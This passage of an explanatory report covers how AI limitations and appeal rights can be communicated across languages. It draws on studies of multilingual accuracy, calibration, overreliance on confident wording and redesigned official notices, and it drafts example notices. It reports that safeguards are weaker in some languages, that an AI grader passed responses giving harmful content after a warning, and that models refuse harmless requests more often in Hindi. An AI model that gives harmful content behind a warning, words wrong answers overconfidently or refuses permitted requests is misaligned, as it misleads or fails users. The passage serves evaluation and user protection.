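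It is hard to tell how far the same is true of languages missing from the page, which covers only 15 of the 42 languages in Global MMLU. Sonnet 4.6's five weakest languages were Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali, and the page includes only one of them, Yoruba. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports only the average across the 42 languages, 94.0%. A model that scored 94.5% in 41 languages and 73.5% in the other would have the same average.

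Information about which kinds of questions are hard for a model may carry over between languages better than an error rate. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o physics tests in many languages, as images of the printed questions. It did best in English and other European languages, but largely the same questions were hard for it in every language. It also did worse when a question required interpreting a picture.

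If this holds for other subjects, a company could translate "this assistant often misreads diagrams" with more confidence than "7 wrong answers in 100". But the model dates from 2024, and the researchers couldn't judge the quality of most of the translated tests. The company would still need to check whether the description is true in the new language, and some failures may occur only in that language.

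### Safeguards in other languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and these safeguards also vary by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. National AI safety institutes and similar public bodies ran the test, led by Singapore's. Native speakers helped check the translated requests, and human reviewers judged whether each response was safe and relevant.

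On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. One exception was requests about private information, where both models did worse in English than in their best other language. The researchers treat the results as indicative, because most languages had one test run and few reviewers. Both models are also old.

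The institutes also had another AI model grade the responses, which is much cheaper than employing people in every language. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often when they differed, the response had opened with a warning and then given harmful information, and the model graded it as acceptable. A developer that relies on automatic grading could therefore publish a figure for each language and get several wrong.

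Newer models can be much more consistent across languages. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 with clearly harmful requests in seven languages, the share of harmless responses ranged from 99.1% to 99.8%. The model wrongly refused 0.21% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in English and 0.94% in Hindi. But the test covered only widely spoken languages, and Anthropic ran a harder version only in English.

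According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognize the need for tests in under-represented languages. For now, developers often have no test results to include in a notice for speakers of those languages.

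### Does a model's confidence fit its accuracy?

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and software can treat the probability of the chosen answer as a measure of confidence. A company could use this measure to decide which answers should carry a warning. Bo and colleagues used a similar method to highlight uncertain words. But a measure that works in English may fail in other languages.

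In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of small models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. They calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, a gap of 15 points. It answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right, a gap of 5 points. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

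They also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, how often does the right one have the higher confidence? Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for four of the models on a test in 15 languages:

| Model | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, other languages | Right answer had higher confidence, English | Right answer had higher confidence, other languages |
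|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80% | 64% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82% | 73% |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 65% | 56% |

The last two columns matter more for warnings. In all eight families, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in English than in other languages. A company that attached warnings to low-confidence answers would therefore miss more wrong answers in other languages, or flag more right ones. Badly placed warnings can do harm, because people in the English-language experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) also rejected some correct answers that expressed doubt.

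The direction of the error also differs. Llama 3's confidence was usually too low outside English, whereas Aya's was too high in every language, including English. A notice to distrust confident answers could be good advice for one model but make people too cautious with another.

These models are much smaller than the leading assistants, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gap also isn't inevitable. Qwen3's developers trained it on text in 119 languages, and its calibration error was almost the same in English as in other languages. Zhou and colleagues also got better estimates for most languages by taking the probability from an earlier stage of the model's calculation, without retraining it. But they studied probabilities inside the model, and users usually see only the text it writes.

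### The same people in two languages

Translators can find equivalents for phrases that show how certain a speaker is, such as "I think" or "definitely", but readers may not react to them in the same way in both languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* by comparing each bilingual participant's choices in two languages.

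The researchers first had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and say how certain each answer was. Speakers of each language rated GPT-4o's phrases about certainty as weak, moderate or strong. For instance, "it could be" counted as weak and "it is definitely" as strong. A program trained on these ratings then sorted the Llama models' phrases.

GPT-4o's wording broadly followed normal usage in each language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

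The researchers then recruited 45 advanced speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Under each question, they saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later. Since nobody saw the answer itself, they had to decide almost entirely from the wording. The researchers left Mandarin out of this experiment because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.

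To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied two shares:

risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in Japanese, this gives 0.789 × 0.1485, or about 11.7%. In English, it gives 0.663 × 0.1126, or about 7.5%.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
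| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Out of 100 strongly worded answers, a Japanese reader would be expected to rely on about 12 wrong ones and an English reader on 7 or 8. More than half of this difference comes from GPT-4o's higher error rate in Japanese, and the rest comes from Japanese readers relying on strong wording more often. If they had relied on it only as often as English readers did, the Japanese figure would have been about 9.9 out of 100.

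The English rate is an average over all three groups, so comparing it with the French speakers' 54.5% doesn't show whether they chose differently in English. When the researchers compared the French speakers' own choices in French and English, they found similar reactions to certainty wording. The French group was probably just more cautious in both languages. The German speakers relied less on strong phrases in German than in English. The Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English, whether the phrase was strong or weak.

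The result for weak phrases matters most for documentation. In this experiment, Japanese users were less likely to take a hedge as a reason to check. Japanese speakers commonly soften a statement with "I think" or "maybe" even when they have no particular doubt, so a reader has good reason to discount such words. A company that sees its assistant hedge more in Japanese might therefore be wrong to conclude that Japanese users are safer. A notice that tells people to "look out for phrases like 'I think'" might help in English but be nearly useless in Japanese.

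### How much weight can the risk figures bear?

The pattern in people's reactions is better evidence than the exact risk estimates. Rathi and colleagues calculated the risks by multiplying how often people relied on answers to geography questions by how often models made errors on exam questions. This assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, which is reasonable when they see only the first words, but someone who reads a whole wrong answer might notice that it makes no sense.

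The measure also leaves out how often a model uses strong wording. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's phrases were strong, so about 3 in 100 of its English answers would be strongly worded, wrong and relied on. That share would be lower in Japanese if fewer than about 27% of the Japanese phrases were strong. Weakly worded answers would add to the total number of wrong answers relied on in both languages, and people relied on weakly worded answers more in Japanese.

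The error rates are also hard to compare because GPT-4o added a certainty phrase in the requested form to 77% of its answers in Japanese but only 29% in English, and the researchers excluded the rest. The English figure of 11.3% therefore describes a fairly small selection of answers. Models also rarely express certainty this way unless asked. People may rely even more on answers without such phrases, because earlier work by the same group found that people relied more on plain statements than on strongly worded ones.

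The error rates are old, since GPT-4o gave its answers between September 2024 and February 2025, but how people read their own language changes more slowly. If a current model's strongly worded answers were wrong 3% of the time in both languages, and people reacted as they did in the experiment, the risk of relying on a wrong answer would be about 2.4% in Japanese and 2.0% in English. Better models would reduce the risk for everyone, but Japanese readers would still rely on about 19% more of the wrong answers than English readers.

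All five languages in the study have many speakers and plenty of digital text, and the participants read English well enough to use English documentation. The study therefore provides no evidence about how a person who reads only Yoruba reacts to certainty wording in Yoruba, a language in which smaller models still make many more mistakes.

### Do expectations carry over?

Many people use an assistant in more than one language, and what they learn about it in one may affect how they use it in another. The bilingual experiment can't show whether this happens. Participants reacted differently to wording in different languages, but they never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't learn how accurate the AI was in either language.

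In a 2025 experiment by Shreyan Biswas, Alexander Erlei and Ujwal Gadiraju, people wrote charity advertisements in English and Spanish with the help of an AI writing assistant. Those who had already used the assistant in Spanish used it less in English. They seem to have assumed it was equally good in both languages, although a model's performance in Spanish is an unreliable guide to its performance in English. However, writing an advertisement is a different task from judging a fact, and current models do well in Spanish, so the result may not apply to factual questions or to languages in which models do worse.

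The danger is greater if good experiences carry over in the same way. Someone who asks Sonnet 4.6 exam questions in English and finds 7 mistakes in 100 may reasonably stop checking. If they then ask 100 such questions in Igbo, they will accept about 23 wrong answers. To prevent this, they need a warning in Igbo, when they switch languages, that the model makes more mistakes in Igbo than in English. A translated notice that repeats the English figure is not enough.

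### A statement for one language

To describe a model's limitations usefully, a company would report how many answers were wrong in the reader's own language, out of what total and for what kind of question, along with the model version and test date. It would also tell readers how much weight to give confident wording, which it has to find out by testing people who use that language, and state what it has not tested.

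The instruction to users may also need to change. "Open the source before you use this answer" is good advice for English readers, but it doesn't help someone who reads only Yoruba if the source is in English.

Here is a draft for Yoruba speakers, which the company would translate and then test on readers. The numbers are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest is an illustration:

"We tested this assistant on exam questions. It got about 20 of 100 wrong in Yoruba and about 7 of 100 wrong in English. Its answers can sound sure and still be wrong. We suggest asking a person who knows the subject before you act on an answer about health, law or money. We have not tested its answers about local laws and services."

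A "details" link could give the model version, date and effort setting, also in Yoruba. The sentence about English is for bilingual readers, who could avoid many mistakes by asking important questions in English. It does little for people who speak only Yoruba, so a company that needs to shorten the text should cut it first. The sentence about sounding sure is the weakest part because it gives no number. A company that had tested this in Yoruba could replace it with its own result, such as "When it sounded sure, 15 of 100 answers were wrong".

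Like other warnings, this one could make people reject good answers as well as bad ones, so the draft's advice is to check only answers that could do serious harm.

Measuring the error rate takes a modest amount of work. With 100 questions and 20 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. With 400 questions and the same error rate, it falls to about 4 points, which is precise enough to distinguish 20 mistakes per 100 from 7. Testing 24 languages would take 9,600 answers, and people would have to check the translated questions and at least some of the grading.

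If the company has not tested a language, the notice should simply say so, for example, "We have not tested this assistant in Igbo. We expect more mistakes than in English." This is less helpful than a number, but better than giving Igbo readers the English figure. The notice should also describe the model people are using. Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score and Haiku 5.5's is 87.0%, so if a service switches to a smaller model to save money, it also has to change the number in the notice.

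## Can a notice tell people how to appeal a decision made with AI?

A notice can tell people how to appeal, and the evidence for this is better than for most other documentation because researchers have counted what people did after getting redesigned official letters. The bigger problem is often the office that receives the appeal, especially if nobody there reads the sender's language.

An appeal route is the steps a person takes to have a decision or sanction reviewed. It is easier to explain than a limitation because someone appealing needs an instruction and a deadline, usually only once, for a case they already know, while a user has to apply a limitation to every new answer.

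It is also easier to tell whether the notice works. An office can count how many people appeal on time and how many of them win, and it needs both numbers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people appeal under an old notice and 8 win, while 40 appeal under a new one and 12 win. The success rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, but four more people have had a wrong decision corrected. If wins had stayed at 8, the new notice would have created more work without correcting any more decisions.

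### Which rights does the notice have to explain?

That depends on whether the notice is for an affected person or a user. An affected person, such as someone refused a loan, may not know that AI played any part. A user whose chatbot account the company has suspended knows that AI is involved, but may not know which rule they broke. In the EU, different laws cover the two cases:

| Right | Who can use it | What it provides | Applies from |
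|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone seriously affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone about whom software alone made a decision with serious effects | Usually, human review and a chance to contest the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A user whose posts or account a hosting service has restricted | Reasons, any use of automation, and ways to seek redress | 17 February 2024 |
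| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A user of an online platform that has imposed such a restriction | A free complaint within at least six months, which software alone may not decide | 17 February 2024 |

(The largest platforms had to comply with the last two in 2023.)

All four rules leave the language of the notice to general standards of clarity.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made with AI in fields such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The deployer, rather than the developer, must provide the explanation, and it must be "clear and meaningful", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The postponement of the rules on high-risk systems did not change Article 86's start date, because the European Parliament and Council delayed only three sections of the Act's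 third chapter. The European Commission's *Article 86* lists this right in the ninth chapter, under "Remedies".

The right is weaker in practice than its start date suggests. People can ask for an explanation involving a high-risk system, but the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to tell them about the system, because that duty has been postponed. The postponed rules also define which systems are high-risk, so a deployer could argue that it has nothing to explain until those rules apply. The exemption for older systems is also broadly worded and may cover Article 86. A court will probably have to settle these points.

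*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. But Article 86 does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. That obligation has to come from another law, such as the national rules on appeals against public bodies, or from the company's own complaints procedure.

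Article 22 of the GDPR provides for a review only when software makes the decision alone. A decision may still count as automated if an employee approves whatever the software recommends. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's dismissals of several drivers were automated decisions, since the human involvement was little more than symbolic. If the caseworkers in the earlier benefits example really check each flagged file, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and claimants have to use the ordinary benefit appeals process.

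The Digital Services Act was written with social networks in mind, and it is uncertain how far it protects someone whose chatbot account is suspended. Article 17 applies to services that store what users provide, which may include a chatbot that saves conversations. Article 20 applies only if the service also spreads users' content to the public, and most chatbot conversations are private. A company can still offer a complaint procedure voluntarily, and its notice has to describe the actual procedure.

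### Does a clearer notice change what people do?

The best evidence comes from New York, where people accused of minor offences get a paper court summons. Many miss the date, and the court then issues a warrant for their arrest. The city redesigned the form to put the date and place of the hearing at the top and the consequence of missing court in bold. It also used plain language to tell people to attend or plead by post.

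Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, found that the share of people who missed court fell from 47% to 40.8% with the new form. They then tested text message reminders on people who already had the new form, and the share fell from 37.9% to 29.9%. According to J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders Decreased Failure to Appear in Court*, the evaluation covered 20,000 people in 2017 and 2018. Together, the form and the messages prevented about 30,000 arrest warrants over three years.

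Fishbane and colleagues concluded that many people who missed court were effectively unaware of the date rather than skipping it deliberately. In separate experiments, members of the public were more likely than criminal justice professionals to think that people missed court on purpose, and this belief reduced their support for clearer information. A benefits office or an AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that everyone who doesn't appeal accepts the decision.

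Letters about benefits and health insurance have had similar effects. In 2015, Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli reported a trial with 35,050 Californians who had not claimed a tax credit they were probably owed, even after a first letter from the tax authority. About 14% of those sent a second letter in much the same complex style responded, compared with 23% of those sent a simplified one. In another trial, Richard Domurat, Isaac Menashe and Wesley Yin (2021) wrote to about 87,000 Californian households that had not chosen a health insurance plan. A reminder of the deadline raised enrolment by 1.3 percentage points, or 16%.

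Appealing is harder than what the New York defendants had to do, which was mainly to turn up in court. A person who appeals has to disagree with an authority and perhaps find evidence. The redesigned form also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the results how much the position of the date mattered by itself. It would still be surprising if a clear deadline helped people get to court but didn't help people who wanted to appeal.

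### How many people appeal, and how many win?

Americans rarely appeal when a health insurer refuses a claim. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on the government website HealthCare.gov. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of those refusals, or about 309 in every 100,000. Insurers upheld 66% of the refusals that patients appealed and overturned the rest, which is about 105 in every 100,000 refusals overall.

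The success rate was higher the year before, at 44%. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* reports that insurers upheld 56% of the denials that customers appealed.

Patients generally have 180 days to appeal, so a short deadline is unlikely to explain why so few do. Many may not know all their options. A patient who loses an appeal to the insurer can often take the case to an independent reviewer, but in a 2023 survey only 40% of insured adults, and 34% of those with HealthCare.gov-type plans, thought they had this right. In 2024, patients took only about 4% of lost appeals further.

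These figures don't mean that a third of all 85 million refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Many refusals also don't call for an appeal. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave, and a new claim can often fix these problems. KFF can't tell from the data which refusals involved AI, and its analysis doesn't break down appeals by the patient's language.

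### Do people act more when official material is in their language?

Evidence from American elections suggests that translated information helps people exercise their rights. Counties must provide election materials in Spanish once enough of their citizens speak Spanish and little English. In 2011, the political scientist Daniel Hopkins compared places just above and just below the legal threshold. He found that Spanish-language assistance increased turnout among citizens who spoke little English. But this assistance includes bilingual staff at polling stations as well as translated documents, so the translations may explain only part of the increase.

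A case about Facebook is closer to AI companies' sanctions on users. The Oversight Board is an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions about posts. The Board's *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India* examines a November 2020 post that shared a 17-minute interview from a Punjabi-language broadcaster. The user had added a warning that a Hindu nationalist organisation was threatening India's Sikh minority. After one complaint, a human reviewer removed the post for supporting a dangerous organisation, and software restricted the user's account.

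None of the groups in the post was on Facebook's list of dangerous organisations, and the company couldn't identify which words had led to the removal. It had told the user that it couldn't consider an appeal because the pandemic had left it short of reviewers. It restored the post only after the Board selected the case.

The Board was concerned that Facebook's rules were not available in Punjabi, which has about 30 million speakers in India. It recommended translating the public rules and the detailed internal ones that moderators use. It also called for Facebook to return to human review of appeals and to publish error rates by country and language.

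Meta acted on the first recommendation only in part. Meta (2021) reported that it had finished an Urdu translation of the public rules and was working on a Punjabi one, but it changed its commitment from implementing the recommendation "fully" to "in part". Meta (2022) then announced versions in Punjabi, Gujarati, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. By mid-2022, according to Meta (2022), the rules were available in 68 translations.

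In a later case, Meta told the Oversight Board that the company's internal rules, by contrast, existed only in English. It said this was meant to keep enforcement consistent around the world, and that all its moderators were fluent in English. On error rates by language, the Board noted that in late 2023 Meta was still working out how to measure accuracy.

Updates to the public rules also reached readers of other languages late. Meta found that translating an update into one language took about a week, but finishing all the translations could take four to six weeks, and it decided it could not speed this up. A user could therefore break a new rule before they could read it. Notices about particular violations were further behind. In late 2021, English-speaking Facebook users were getting more specific explanations of hate speech decisions, while Meta was still testing these in Spanish, Arabic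 and Portuguese.

The case shows that a company can translate its rules quickly once someone insists. It is weaker evidence that the missing translation caused the mistake, since Facebook blamed the length and complexity of the video. Even a perfect notice in Punjabi would not have helped this user, because there was nobody to review the appeal.

### A decision notice, rewritten

Here is an invented notice of the kind that a benefits office might send:

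"Further to the verification procedure under Regulation 14(2), and having regard to the output of the automated risk assessment instrument, the Office has determined that the claimant's entitlement to housing support does not subsist from 1 November 2026. The claimant may lodge a request for reconsideration within 28 days of the date of this notification, failing which the determination shall become final."

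A claimant could read this twice without realising that the money has stopped. This version is for a claimant who reads Vietnamese, and the office would send it in Vietnamese:

> 2 November 2026
>
> We have stopped your housing benefit from 1 November 2026. If you disagree, ask us to review this decision by Monday 30 November 2026.
>
> Your form says that you earn €900 a month. Your employer's records say €1,400. The limit is €1,200.
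>
> A computer program compared these figures and marked your claim for checking. A caseworker then read your file and made the decision. We are not accusing you of fraud.
>
> To ask for a review, tick "I disagree" on the enclosed form and post it, or phone us on the free number above. If you have a recent payslip, send a copy. If you don't have one yet, send the form anyway. After 30 November, we may refuse to review the decision.
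>
> A different caseworker will review your case.
>
> For help in Vietnamese, phone the same number and say "tiếng Việt". You can write to us in Vietnamese. The City Advice Centre can also help you for free and is independent of this office.

The rewritten notice is much longer, but its first paragraph is enough for someone who reads no further. The notice gives the deadline as a date because "within 28 days" makes the claimant find the date of the letter and count. Like the New York summons, it also puts the deadline near the top and explains what happens if the reader misses it.

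The two pay figures are probably more useful than any description of the software. A claimant who lost a second job in September can see at once that the employer's records are out of date. The claimant would not know what to correct if the notice read only "our system identified a discrepancy."

The sentence about the caseworker has to be true. If staff approve nearly every flag without reading the file, the notice hides an automated decision and may mislead the claimant about their rights under the GDPR. The office should also be careful about adding the tool's error rate. In the earlier example, about 70% of flags fell on sound claims, but this letter goes only to people whom a caseworker has decided against, and the share of those decisions that are wrong could be much lower. The share of past reviews that claimants won would be more relevant than the tool's error rate.

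The office should send a copy in its own working language with the same reference number, so that an adviser who doesn't read Vietnamese can help. It also has to know which language to use, and the simplest way to find out is to ask on the claim form.

A notice about a suspended AI account needs some different information. It might read: "We suspended your account for 30 days because our software judged that your message of 1 November asked for help to make a weapon. No person has checked this. To appeal, use the link below. You do not need to log in." The last sentence matters because someone locked out of the account can't use an appeal form inside it. The company can also ask a few simple questions, such as whether the message was for a novel or for schoolwork. Meta found in experiments that structured information from users may make appeal reviews more accurate.

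Someone who really wants to build a weapon could learn from such a specific notice which wording to avoid. The company can reduce this risk by identifying only the message and the rule, which are all an honest user needs to appeal, without explaining how the software detected the message.

### What if nobody can handle the appeal in that language?

A clear notice in Vietnamese may then do little more than lead people to send letters that nobody answers. An accurate notice can also be of little use if it tells people to phone a line where speakers of their language wait for hours. In 2023, the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS tested the Florida phone line for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Callers who chose Spanish waited nearly two and a half hours on average to reach a person, compared with 36 minutes for those who chose English.

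An experiment by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) suggests how much difference help with an application can make. They studied 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for help with buying food but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those the researchers did not contact enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got information about the programme and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The information raised enrolment by itself, but the offer of help added more.

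The notice should be translated even if the office reads only its own language, though help should then be provided along with it. A claimant who understands the deadline can ask a relative or an advice centre to write the appeal. If the claimant can't read the letter, they may not learn of the deadline until it has passed.

American health insurance rules offer a model. If at least 10% of the people in a county are literate only in the same non-English language, insurers there must offer phone help in that language, including with appeals. They must also provide the notice in that language on request, and include a line in that language in the English version explaining how to get help. The threshold is a weakness because it excludes people whose language is less common locally.

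Handling appeals in more languages need not cost much, because so few people appeal. Suppose an office refuses 20,000 claims a year, 400 of them from people who read only Vietnamese. If a clear notice leads 10% of those 400 to appeal, and translation and an interpreter cost €100 per appeal, the 40 appeals would cost €4,000 a year. The cost per appeal would be higher for a language with only two or three appeals a year, but the office could share interpreters with other public bodies.

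AI can help both the claimant and the office. KFF mentions that AI tools may help patients appeal a refusal. A claimant could explain the case to a chatbot in Vietnamese and get a letter in the office's language, and the office could use machine translation to read appeals in Vietnamese. Because the translation may contain errors, the reviewer should keep the original, and someone who knows both languages should check the translation before the office rejects an appeal.

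At a minimum, the office can accept an appeal in any language and treat it as on time if it arrives by the deadline, however long the translation takes. It can also compare how often people appeal and how often they win between language versions of the notice. If Vietnamese readers appeal half as often as others with similar cases, they may not understand the notice. If they appeal just as often but win half as often, the office should look at how it translates and reviews their appeals.
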